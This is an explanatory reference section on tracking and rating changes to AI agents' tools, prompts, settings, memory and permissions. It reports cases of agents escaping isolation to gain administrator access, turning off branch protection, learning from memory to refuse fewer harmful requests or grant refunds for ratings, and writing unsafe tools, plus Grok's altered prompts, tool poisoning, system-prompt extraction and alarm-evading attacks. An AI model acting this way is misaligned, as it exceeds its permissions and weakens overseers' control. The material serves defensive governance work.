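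Adding tools lowered scores the most, by almost a full point, and rewriting tool descriptions lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools or inputs had little effect. In one task, an agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names and returned every train between the two cities. After an edit, the tool's description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up two codes, searched only those two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5, even though searching by city name still worked.

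Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers, so some decline is likely whatever the edits are. Their check with real versions has the same weakness. In that test, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on historical versions than on current ones. Both results fit the view that agents do worse when their tools differ from the ones a task was designed around, but they don't show that updates make tools worse in general. Newer models may also cope better. Adding a memory component raised GPT-5.4's score on the edited servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost.

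### What each check costs and leaves open

| Check | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | Almost nothing | Everything behind the name |
| Version pin | Security fixes wait until someone moves the pin | Unpinned libraries, outside services, remote servers |
| Hash of the full definition | Someone has to review every edit, including corrected spelling | Code, defaults the definition doesn't state, behaviour |
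| Pinned address | Almost nothing | Whatever the operator runs there |
| Hash of the code and its libraries | A review of each release; impossible for most remote servers | Outside services, data and settings |
| Tying each call to a version | About 10 milliseconds per call in a test across several machines, and 37% lower throughput under heavy load; profiles for each tool | Mistakes in the profiles; tools that were malicious when approved |
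| Repeated test calls | 8,412 test calls alongside 1,180 real ones in the cheaper ProbeID run, after a setup of 152,348 | Rare inputs, and side effects that don't appear in the answer |

The shop could hash the ticket server's definitions every time its client fetches them, and regularly look up a few invented tickets to see whether the answers change. Neither check would reveal that the firm had started passing customers' tickets to someone else. The shop can reduce this risk only by limiting what it sends, for example with a rule that blocks the agent from including payment details in calls to the ticket server.

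## Changes to instructions and settings, and changes an agent makes to itself

An employee at the shop can change what the support agent does without changing its permissions or tools. If she deletes "never promise a refund" from its instructions, the agent may start promising refunds in its drafts. A solver would still show that the old and new permission policies are equivalent, and every tool would still match its stored hash.

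Companies that offer AI systems write similar instructions, called the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. Some have published accounts of what happened when a system prompt or setting changed.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other topics, including baseball and video games, according to Newsday (2025).

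xAI's statement appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday reports that this person was an xAI employee. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the employee got around it.

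Users noticed the change before xAI explained it. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had written the answer into it. The replies seemed to have stopped by the next day. xAI published its explanation late that evening, nearly two days after the change.

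xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that anyone could comment on changes to them. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems miss. But as VentureBeat points out, xAI didn't disclose exactly what had changed or how the change had got past review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped it. There had also been a warning. In February, an employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, and Grok was told to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

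The next failure came less than two months later. On 7 July, a software update brought discontinued instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). By then, Grok had started calling itself "MechaHitler". A review of edits to the prompt file could easily miss such an update, because the code determines which instructions reach the model. To catch it, a monitor would have to compare the complete text that the model receives.

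xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a prompt to see what each part does. In the account that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI blames three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to go along with hateful threads. A reviewer might have questioned the line about giving offence, but the one about tone looks like ordinary advice on good writing.

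### Changes that suppliers make

A post-mortem is a company's own account of a failure and its causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in 2026 to three changes, none of which altered a permission rule:

| Start | Change | Duration | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, fell from high to medium | 34 days | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
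| 26 March | Claude Code cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour; a bug repeated this on every later turn | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | 4 days | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The new line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the drop only when it ran ablations with a broader set of tests, and the drop affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A 3% drop on one evaluation is weak evidence of serious harm, but the first tests had missed it.

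The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Since each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had records of what it had changed and when, but a customer would have had much less information.

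Users could have raised the reasoning effort themselves, and Claude Code displayed notices about the setting, but most kept the new default. Changing a default therefore changes the behaviour of most agents that use it.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that could make the model less capable, it also plans a waiting period and a gradual release.

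A supplier can also change how a model behaves without changing its name or its prompt. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a faulty server configuration that went live on 25 August 2025. It occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers, or obvious errors in code, until Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. Customers who used the same models through other companies' platforms were unaffected, so two customers with identical settings could have had different results.

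Outsiders may be unable to tell which part of a system has changed. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt and compared it with the version after the withdrawal. He found wording changes that could have contributed to the flattery. If he was right, a customer who recorded only the model's name would have missed part of the change.

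### Settings that govern approval and logging

Settings for approval and logging deserve their own class because they give the shop a chance to notice most other bad changes later. If a changed instruction leads the support agent to promise refunds, the staff member who reads its drafts can restore the old instruction. If someone had already let the agent send replies without approval, the promises would have gone straight to customers.

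Suppose an employee redirects the agent's logs on Monday (change D), and a colleague connects the email tool on Tuesday (change A). If the shop records change events in the same logs, the person watching the old address sees neither the new tool nor the emails, and it looks to her as if nothing happened. The redirection may be innocent, such as a move to a better logging service, but it affects whether anyone notices the next change.

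Some settings in this class don't look like approval settings. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to give the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode a list of the repositories, storage and web domains an organisation trusts. Adding a domain to this list lets the agent send data there without any change to the permission rules. Users can also choose which model the classifier uses. Anthropic notes that installed extensions called mods can approve some calls that a deny rule would otherwise block.

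Oversight can weaken even when no one edits the instructions or settings. If a user writes "don't push" in a conversation, the classifier blocks attempts to push code to a shared repository. It rereads the conversation before each decision to find this instruction. When the harness shortens a long conversation, it may remove the message, and the restriction then no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

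Switching to a looser mode can also add a check. When a session enters automatic mode, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that approves every shell command, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. If a user has such a rule, commands that would have run without review go to the classifier instead. The effect of change C at the shop therefore depends on which allow rules the shop already had.

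Records of past decisions also belong in this class, because later decisions rely on them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, includes approval records, quarantine lists and the snapshots used to undo changes. For example, an outdated approval can let through something that nobody would approve today.

### Who started the change

Knowing who started a change helps the shop work out where to look for a record of it and who can reverse it.

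| Who started it | Example | What the shop can find |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator | Withdraws the agent's access to the payment table | A new setting in the database |
| A user | Switches a running session to automatic mode | Nothing in the settings files |
| A supplier | Lowers the default reasoning effort | A notice, or only different behaviour |
| An outsider | Hides an instruction in a ticket, which the agent saves as a note | An edit by the agent |
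| The agent | Saves a note about which replies customers liked | An edit by the agent |

The changes in the last two rows leave the same trace, so the shop can tell them apart only if it knows what the agent had read before it wrote the note. Changing an agent's configuration is also a method of attack, and MITRE, a US non-profit, has a separate entry for it in its catalogue.

How the source of a change is classified can depend on who is classifying it. To xAI, the employee who changed Grok's prompt was an insider acting without permission, while to people on X the change came from the supplier. In July, someone released the update that altered Grok's instructions, apparently without meaning to. A record of who started a change therefore can't replace a record of who approved it, or of what they thought they were approving.

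### Four things people call self-modification

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to stored state that will shape its own later behaviour. A note that lasts only for the current task doesn't count. People also use the word for several kinds of behaviour that need different controls.

An agent that edits its own settings can change the rules meant to limit it. Claude Code therefore protects certain files, including its own settings, its list of tool servers and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve writes to these files in advance. In automatic mode, the classifier decides whether to allow the writes, while bypass mode allows them.

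Such a list covers only the files on it, so it misses branch protection, a setting on the project's hosting service that the agent in Pluto Security's example switched off. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around controls meant to isolate them and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

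An agent that asks for a permission hasn't modified itself, because a person or another program decides whether to grant it. NVIDIA's OpenShell works this way when an agent proposes a network rule. This separation fails if the agent can answer its own request, so Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window. A user also can't change Claude Code's permission mode by asking the model in chat, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

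An agent that writes itself a new tool may have the same permissions as before, as in Amazon's L3M, but it will repeat the same procedure, including any mistakes, in later tasks. The new tool can also affect oversight. For example, Claude Code protects the folder where the agent saves mods it has written, which makes sense because an installed mod can approve calls.

An agent that creates another agent writes the new agent's instructions without changing its own settings. The rule that rights can only be narrowed when delegated restricts what the new agent is allowed to do, but not what it is told to do. In automatic mode, Claude Code's classifier checks the task description before the new agent starts, its actions as it runs, and its work and final report when it finishes. If the classifier flags the report, the first agent still receives it, with a warning.

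In ordinary sessions, Claude Code exempts the agent's own memory notes from the protection that covers its settings. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a note can do.

### What self-made memory and tools did in tests

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that learn from their own work. Their paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, uses "misevolution" for changes from this learning that lead to unintended and harmful results, even when nobody attacks the agent.

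Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software bugs three times and summarise the strategies it had used. They then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the summaries and 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent used for comparison had no memory at all, so adding any long text about coding might have caused some of this change.

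Another experiment used 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent had to handle a new request after being given a history in which certain actions had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent whose history rewarded reassurance suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. On average, the seven models tested chose an action that worked against the user or the business in 71.8% of cases. They never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the figure shows how strongly bad lessons can influence a model but doesn't tell us how often agents learn them.

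In a longer simulation, Shao and colleagues had a customer-service agent collect its own experience over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The timing is approximate because each check used only ten test requests, but a single conversation seems to have been enough to cause the change.

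In the test of self-made tools, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive. The second was similar but contained a danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Another model judged the results. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

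The tool was flawed in 34.5% of the second tasks. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Scanning each new tool would therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe cases. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping tools, since a model that writes insecure code might do so whether or not it saves the code for later.

Agents also learned by changing their workflow, the sequence of steps they follow, and by turning other people's code into tools. In the workflow test, software searched for the sequence that did best on programming tasks. The best one made three attempts and combined them. It tended to pick the most detailed answer even when that answer was dangerous, although the sequence itself looks harmless. To test outside code, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects. Each remedy in the table is a short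 added instruction, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself.

| Test | Before the change | After the change | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused: memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful requests refused: workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Malicious projects refused: Qwen3-235B | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The instructions helped in every case but never solved the problem. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

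### What researchers have found since

Later work supports the concern about memory and shows that deleting a malicious skill doesn't reliably stop agents from reproducing its harmful pattern, though the effect varies greatly by model. In EVOMAL, an attack described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library that agents used as examples when writing their own, then removed those eight. By the fifth round, agents running on Qwen3 still wrote and saved a skill with the planted pattern in 68% of tasks, compared with 29.4% for Gemma4. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, the rate returned to normal immediately.

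Other studies in the survey describe three problems that a check on incoming text would miss, because none of them needs malicious text. One study found that agents may save a user's passing claim as a lasting fact or procedure without recording who made it. Another found that true memories about a user can make a harmful request look legitimate. A third found that a filter can pass several harmless-looking fragments, which the agent then combines into a dangerous instruction when it summarizes them.

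The survey found much less evidence about repair. Studies often measure whether a defence blocks a harmful action, but they rarely test whether the lesson that led to the action returns once the agent resumes learning.

### When a self-made change becomes active

A note that the agent has saved does nothing until something uses it. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision. They describe an agent at time *t* as four parts that can change:

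A(t) = (model, memory, tools, workflow).

In their account, the agent gets from A(t) to A(t+1) as follows:

1. It carries out a task and receives feedback.
2. The system proposes possible updates based on what happened.
3. It selects one update, or none, using a score for usefulness and a check on whether the update is authorised.
4. It stores the selected update, revises it, ignores it or puts it in quarantine.

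An update becomes active later, when the system gives it authority over a decision. Looking up a note doesn't count as activation if the agent treats it only as background.

Suppose the support agent drafts a refund offer, a member of staff sends it, and the customer leaves a five-star rating. The agent writes "Customer 4417 was pleased with a refund." A week later it condenses its notes to "Customers are pleased with refunds", and then it writes a skill that begins "Offer a refund first." These small changes in wording have turned a fact about one customer into a rule for all of them. If the agent wrote the note in March but the harness doesn't load the skill until June, the note takes effect in June. The shop would need a record of both dates to trace later refunds back to the note.

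The five stars make the note useful but authorise nothing. Chen and colleagues call a step from evidence about one case to a more general or more powerful role a promotion. They consider it safe only if all of these hold:

- Someone or something has authorised the new role.
- Restrictions on the original, such as applying to one customer, still hold where the new version will be used.
- The system has kept any evidence against the lesson.
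- People can trace the new version back to its source.

The agent's summary fails at least the second condition, because it drops the customer's number.

Permissions can also become outdated when the agent that holds them changes. The survey describes a proposal by Zhang and Zhang to give each permission two limits. The first sets the most the permission can ever allow, and the second lists the changes to the agent after which the permission remains valid. For example, permission to send email could lapse when the agent acquires a new skill for writing replies, even though sending email is still within the first limit.

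### Forbidding self-modification, or recording and testing it

The main argument for a ban is that tests and repairs have worked poorly. Several weeks of testing missed the effect of one line in Claude Code's prompt. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have passed a test at round 50, shortly before its collapse, and none of the instructions the researchers added restored an agent to its earlier level of safety. A ban on editing certain files is also simple to enforce, because the operating system can make them read-only.

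But a complete ban would give up real benefits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, memory recovered about half of what GPT-5.4 lost when its tools changed. A ban would also be hard to define, because an agent that can save files can save a script or a list of tips and find it again later. If the shop blocks the official memory folder, the agent may leave the same notes among its ordinary work files, where nobody looks for them. And a ban wouldn't have prevented the Grok or Claude Code failures, which began with changes made by people, so the shop needs to record and test changes to instructions in any case.

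The argument for banning a change an agent makes to itself is strong when people might be unable to see or reverse a bad result. If an agent can switch off its own logging or approval, a record may never reach anyone, and the agent may already have altered any tests that run afterwards. The argument also covers the agent's own permissions, which a person can change on the rare occasions when that is needed. For memory, tools and workflows, recording and testing changes is better than banning them, provided that the agent can't edit the records or the tests.

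Claude Code divides these cases in roughly the same place, but the results on memory suggest that its exemption for notes is too permissive for an agent that deals with strangers. A compromise is to let the agent store notes freely but load them only after a person has read them, which is realistic only if the agent writes no more than a few notes a day.

The shop could also give the agent ten invented tickets every night, some with unreasonable demands for refunds. If a bad lesson affects one such ticket in five, ten tickets have an 89% chance of revealing it, assuming each ticket is an independent test. If it affects one in 20, the chance is 40%, so the shop would need more tickets or several nights to find it.

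## A classification of change events

Suppose two employees keep the shop's record of changes. When the outside firm updates the ticket server, one writes "routine update" and the other writes "unapproved change to a tool". Both are right, but a colleague who later searches the record for unapproved changes will find only one of the entries. With a shared classification, both employees would answer the same questions using the same terms.

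Several existing classifications cover part of this. People built them to describe attacks, to file log records or to list an agent's parts.

### Catalogues of attacks and incidents

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry "Modify AI Agent Configuration" (AML.T0081) covers attackers who edit an agent's configuration files, for example to plant hidden instructions or switch off a security control. MITRE notes that such an edit can outlast a single agent and affects every agent that shares the files.

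ATLAS describes only what adversaries do, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes. The entry applies if an intruder redirects the shop's logs, but not if an employee makes the same edit while moving to a better logging service. Either way, the person watching the old address can no longer see what the agent is doing, and on the day of the change, the shop may not know which has happened.

Another entry, "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" (AML.T0110), covers tools that do something other than what they claim. In July 2026 MITRE divided it into three techniques:

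- **Definition and instructions:** the attacker changes text the model reads, such as a tool's description or input format.
- **Implementation:** the attacker changes the tool's code. MITRE's example is an email tool that adds a hidden blind copy, as postmark-mcp did.
- **Runtime response:** the tool returns answers written to steer the model.

The division is useful to a defender because a hash of the tool's definition can detect only changes to the definition. But the rewrite also changed what counts as tool poisoning. The older wording, in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, describes attackers who compromise harmless tools an agent already uses, while the new wording includes tools that were malicious when published. An organisation that compares its case counts from before and after July might be counting different things.

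Incident registers may also miss changes that haven't yet caused a problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) indexes incidents and research demonstrations by a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It uses the list to make cases searchable, not to rate their severity. SAFE, a proposal described in SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), would give organisations a confidential channel for reporting agents' misbehaviour and near misses. Neither is a natural place to record that an employee has connected an email tool the agent hasn't used yet.

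### Categories for log records

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs that lets analysts search records from different products in the same way. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 added fields for AI in March 2026, such as which model was running and how much text it processed. In the same article, AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to ratify OCSF by June, but the ITU (2026) still called it a draft in a document posted in late August.

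OCSF already has classes for changes to accounts, users' privileges and device settings, according to lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a copy of a development version. Change E, which withdraws the agent's access to the payment table, fits the privilege class well. The new AI fields help an analyst see which model queried a database, but according to lmodel's page on them, they attach only to records of API calls, database activity and running programs, not to the classes for changed permissions or settings.

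OCSF also does not consistently record whether a change widens or narrows access. For groups of users, lmodel's copy lists separate values for assigning and revoking privileges. For other managed entities, such as policies, it includes a general value for updates, which covers edits that widen a policy and those that narrow it. The types named in Query's *Managed Entity* are device, user, group, organisation, policy and email, so an AI agent or a tool would have to go under "other".

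OWASP's standard for observing agents builds on OCSF. The examples in its *AOS tracing with OCSF* are all actions, such as a database query or one agent handing a task to another. Microsoft has a separate format for agent events in Sentinel, its security monitoring product. The format has no fixed list of event types because agents' actions are so varied and new. This avoids a list that would soon go out of date, but two products could record the same change of permission mode in different words.

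Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, does sort Claude Code's events into fixed categories. Elastic's *Claude Code* describes a technical preview that handles thirteen types of event, including these:

| Event | Category |
|---|---|
| Permission mode changed; hook registered | Configuration |
| Connection to a tool server | Network |
| Plugin loaded | Library |
| Permission decision on a tool call | Identity and access management |
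| Skill activated | None |

These categories let an analyst search agents' network connections alongside those of every other program, but they are less suited to finding changes. A search for "configuration" would find the switch to automatic mode (change C) but not the new email server (change A), which would appear as a network connection. None of the thirteen types covers edits to permission rules or instruction files. When a user chooses "don't ask again", the saved approval appears only as the source of a permission decision. Elastic suggests searching for such decisions as a possible sign of risk.

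### Lists of an agent's parts

Other proposals start from the agent's configuration. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) treats each prompt, tool, model, skill and policy as a separate, typed item. Each edit creates a new revision of the item and leaves the old one in place, and a baseline lists the exact revision of every item. Quessadda-Vial compared five platforms for running AI applications and found that all keep versions of prompts, but none provides a fixed baseline of the whole configuration.

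With such a history, the shop could see exactly what changed and what it was before. But an item's type doesn't show whether a new revision of a policy is wider or narrower than the last. ACM also keeps runtime events separate from the configuration, so it might not record a mode switch in a running session as a new revision.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It requires new authorisation for changes to an agent's model, tool definitions or permissions, but lets conversations and user instructions change freely as long as someone can check them later. A note that the support agent saves to memory is hard to classify, since it comes from one conversation but affects later ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about instructions and treats every change to a system prompt as a change of model that must be validated. That would catch the deletion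 of "never promise a refund", but it would also require validation for a corrected spelling mistake.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes an inventory of an agent's risky parts, has the closest thing to a classification of changes. It tested the proposal by randomly making changes to sample inventories, such as added tools, wider permissions, more autonomy, longer-lasting memory, disabled logging, removed approval steps and a new model provider. Software that compared the versions detected every change of this kind. Such changes are easy to find once someone has declared them in fixed fields, but an undeclared change, like the power of the PocketOS token, would be missing from both versions.

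Change D, in which an employee sends the agent's logs to a new address, shows how much the purpose of a classification matters:

| Classification | Purpose | How it would record change D |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Describe attacks | Only if an attacker made the change |
| OCSF | Give security logs a common format | Probably as an update to something of type "other" |
| Elastic | Make Claude Code's logs searchable | No matching event type |
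| Microsoft | Give agents' logs a common format | In whatever words the product uses |
| ACM | Keep a history of the configuration | As a new revision, if logging settings are among the items |
| AgentRiskBOM | Find risky differences between versions | As disabled logging, if sending the logs elsewhere counts |

As of December 2026, no standards body appears to have published a classification of changes to agents. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed single-agent and multi-agent systems as topics for a series of security guidelines, but those guidelines concern protective measures.

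### Eight questions about a change

The scheme below was made for this reference, and no organisation has adopted it. It combines typed parts from ACM, attention to oversight from AgentRiskBOM, and the questions of duration and reach from MITRE's description of configuration attacks. Unlike ATLAS, it applies whether or not anyone meant harm.

| Dimension | Allowed values | Test question |
|---|---|---|
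| What changed | Permission, credential, tool, instructions or memory, model or harness, approval or logging, data within reach | Which stored item would someone have to restore to undo this? |
| Direction | Equivalent, narrower, wider, mixed, unknown | Can the agent do anything new, or do anything without approval that used to need it? What can it no longer do? |
| Initiator | Administrator, user, supplier, outsider, agent, unknown | Who made the edit, and whose request or text led to it? |
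| Authorised | Yes, no, unclear | Can anyone name an entitled person who approved the change and knew what it did? |
| Duration | One action, one session, a fixed period, until someone removes it | If nobody does anything, when does it end? |
| Reach | One agent, several, all, unknown | Which agents use this setting, or could gain the right from one that does? |
| Can it be undone? | Fully, the setting only, no, unknown | If someone restored the old state tomorrow, what harm could remain? |
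| Weakens oversight | Yes, no, unknown | Is there anything a person or monitor could see or stop yesterday but can't today? |

A signature alone does not establish that a change was authorised. For the PocketOS token, the correct value for authorisation is "unclear", because Crane created the token without knowing what it could do.

Some changes need two values for the initiator. For example, if the agent saves a note because of an instruction hidden in a ticket, the values are "agent" and "outsider". When one installation changes several things, as when a plugin adds a tool and a hook, the shop should record a separate event for each and link them. Otherwise a harmless tool could hide a hook that approves calls. Catalogues of tools might also label an update as additive, breaking or silent, but those labels don't fit changes to a credential or a permission mode.

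### Four levels of severity

Severity depends partly on whether a change lets the agent cause lasting harm without a person approving each action. Harm is lasting if restoring the old setting would not undo it. For example, an email tool meets this condition if the agent can send messages by itself, but not if a person reads and approves each one.

To find the level, start at the top and stop at the first row where any condition is true:

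| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Critical | The change weakens oversight, and nobody can show that it was authorised |
| | The change makes lasting harm possible or clearly more likely, and nobody can show that it was authorised |
| High | The change weakens oversight |
| | The change makes lasting harm possible or clearly more likely |
| | The change lets an agent gain or grant further permissions |
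| | The change crosses a limit that the organisation set in advance |
| | The change is wider or mixed, and nobody can show that it was authorised |
| Moderate | The change is wider or mixed |
| | The change affects instructions, memory, a tool, the model or the harness |
| | Nobody can show that the change was authorised, or one of the eight answers is unknown |
| Low | None of the above |

The scheme uses rules instead of adding up points because points would let good answers cancel out a bad one. Switching off a log, for example, could get a low total if it affected one agent for one day and anyone could switch the log back on. Under the rules, that change is always High or Critical.

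If nobody knows whether a change weakens oversight, the shop should assume that it does. Any other unknown answer gets a provisional Moderate rating, which should change when someone learns more. The shop can't see its suppliers' code, so assuming the worst about these answers too would make almost every update from a supplier Critical. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that too many alerts and approval requests can overwhelm the people and programs doing the monitoring.

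Reviewers use duration and reach to decide which changes within a level to look at first. Who initiated a change does not affect its level, because a permission can lead to the same damage whether a thief or a careless employee granted it.

### The support agent's five changes

The changes in this table happen in order, so the email tool is already connected when the permission mode changes. The last two rows show how much the level depends on authorisation.

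| | A: email tool | B: ticket server | C: automatic mode | D: log address | E: payment table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Tool, credential | Tool | Approval | Logging | Permission |
| Direction | Wider | Unknown | Wider | Equivalent | Narrower |
| Initiator | User | Supplier | User | User | Administrator |
| Duration | Until removed | Until the next version | The session, or until someone resets the default | Until someone changes it back | Until someone restores access |
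| Reach | One agent | Every agent that uses the server | One agent | One agent | One agent |
| Can it be undone? | Setting only | Not by the shop | Setting only | Setting only | Fully |
| Weakens oversight | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Level if authorised | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | Low |
| Level if not | High | Moderate | Critical | Critical | Moderate |

Change A is Moderate because a person still approves every email. Change C is High because the agent can now query the database or send a message without approval. If the shop had switched to automatic mode first, connecting the email tool would also have been High, since the agent could have sent messages by itself immediately. The employee who rates a change therefore needs a form that describes the agent's current state as well as the new tool.

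Change B stays at Moderate in both rows because the shop doesn't know what the new version does. If the shop found that it sends tickets to an advertiser, the level would rise to Critical, because the shop can't get the data back and nobody there agreed to share it.

Change D doesn't alter the agent's permissions, but it ranks above the email tool. This seems right even if the employee had a good reason for the change, because the person at the old address needs to know where to look now.

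The rules also give plausible results for the earlier cases. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt is Critical because the employee bypassed xAI's review and Grok's replies went straight to the public. The line that shortened Claude Code's answers was an authorised change to its instructions, so it is Moderate unless someone shows that it made lasting harm clearly more likely.

### Hard cases

#### A temporary permission that someone renews every day

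When a temporary permission is renewed, the rater should compare the agent's access with what it would have been had the permission expired. For example, a database administrator might let the agent read the payment table for one day, then renew the permission every morning for a month. Each renewal is a widening that needs its own authorisation, because the agent would otherwise have lost its access. A rater who compared each renewal with the day before would see no change and wrongly give it a low level.

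The duration depends on how the renewal happens. If the administrator makes a fresh decision each morning, the duration is one day, and the permission will end if she forgets to renew it. If a script renews it, the permission lasts until someone removes it. The level doesn't depend on duration, so nobody can lower it by splitting a long grant into short ones. The shop should still link the renewals in its record, because otherwise a month of access will look like thirty brief exceptions.

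#### A narrowing that removes a safety tool

To save money, an employee might remove the tool that the support agent uses to pass difficult tickets to a person. The direction of this change is narrower, because the agent can do less than before. But staff will no longer see the tickets that the agent would have passed on, so the answer to the oversight question is yes and the change is High or Critical.

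A rule that approved every reduction in access without review would miss the removal of a protective tool. Treating all removals as suspect would also be a mistake, because withdrawing access is often the quickest way to make an agent safer. The rater needs to ask what the tool was for, which may be hard to tell from its name, especially if the tool had an ordinary use as well as a protective one.

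#### Ten small widenings

Suppose the agent can give customers up to £5 of store credit without approval, and an employee raises the limit by £5 on ten separate days, to £55. Each edit is only Moderate because the shop can cancel credit given by mistake. Comparing the last version with the first also gives Moderate, because a single edit from £5 to £55 would still be a widening that the shop can undo.

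This is why the scheme includes limits set in advance. If the shop had decided that the agent may never give more than £25 on its own, the fifth edit would cross that limit and count as High. An attacker could use small steps deliberately. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* describes malicious behaviour split up or spread over time so that no single event is large enough to set off an alarm. A fixed limit helps only with amounts the shop thought to limit, so somebody also needs to compare the whole configuration with the last reviewed baseline from time to time.

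#### An old permission that someone has just discovered

The agent's access did not change when Crane learned what his token could do. If the shop made a similar discovery, recording it as a new widening would give the wrong date and might send people looking for an edit that never happened, but leaving it out of the record would be worse.

It is better to add the original change to the record, with both the date it happened and the date someone discovered it. The rater should then assess the change using what people know now. Creating the PocketOS token was Critical from the first day, because the token made lasting harm possible and nobody with the authority to approve that power had knowingly done so. ACM separates an item's content from the information people keep about it, so the rater can change the assessment and leave the old revision intact.

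OCSF has a separate class for findings from permissions analysis, and AWS says OCSF version 1.8.0 can help detect unused privileges. A discovery could be recorded in that class, with a link to the original change. If the hosting company had expanded the token's permissions after Crane created it, that expansion would be another change event, with the hosting company as its initiator.

### Where careful people would disagree

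People will probably agree most often on what changed and how long it lasts, since they can look both up. The judgements that determine the highest levels are harder to make.

Two raters could disagree about whether automatic mode weakens oversight. One could point out that a person can no longer refuse a query before it runs. The other could reply that staff were approving queries without reading them, and that a classifier which blocks most attacks is an improvement. The test question is whether anyone has lost the ability to see or stop something, so it favours the first rater. This makes answers more consistent, but it will sometimes classify a real improvement as a weakening. The second rater's argument is a reason to approve the change, and she can make it when the change is considered for approval.

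The shop may have authorised the new ticket server if its contract lets the firm install updates at any time. Some people would say such a contract covers every version, while others would say nobody can approve code that doesn't exist yet. The shop could settle this in advance by listing the kinds of update the contract covers, such as security fixes that don't change the tool's purpose.

The weakest part of the scheme is deciding when harm is "clearly more likely". An instruction to "match the tone of the customer" looks harmless to most readers, but a similar line contributed to Grok's behaviour in July 2025. One person could easily rate the instruction Moderate and another High, and they would learn more from testing it than from arguing further.

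The AgentRiskBOM experiment doesn't show how well people agree, because software compared fields that were already filled in. Nobody has tested the eight questions on independent raters, so their reliability is unknown.

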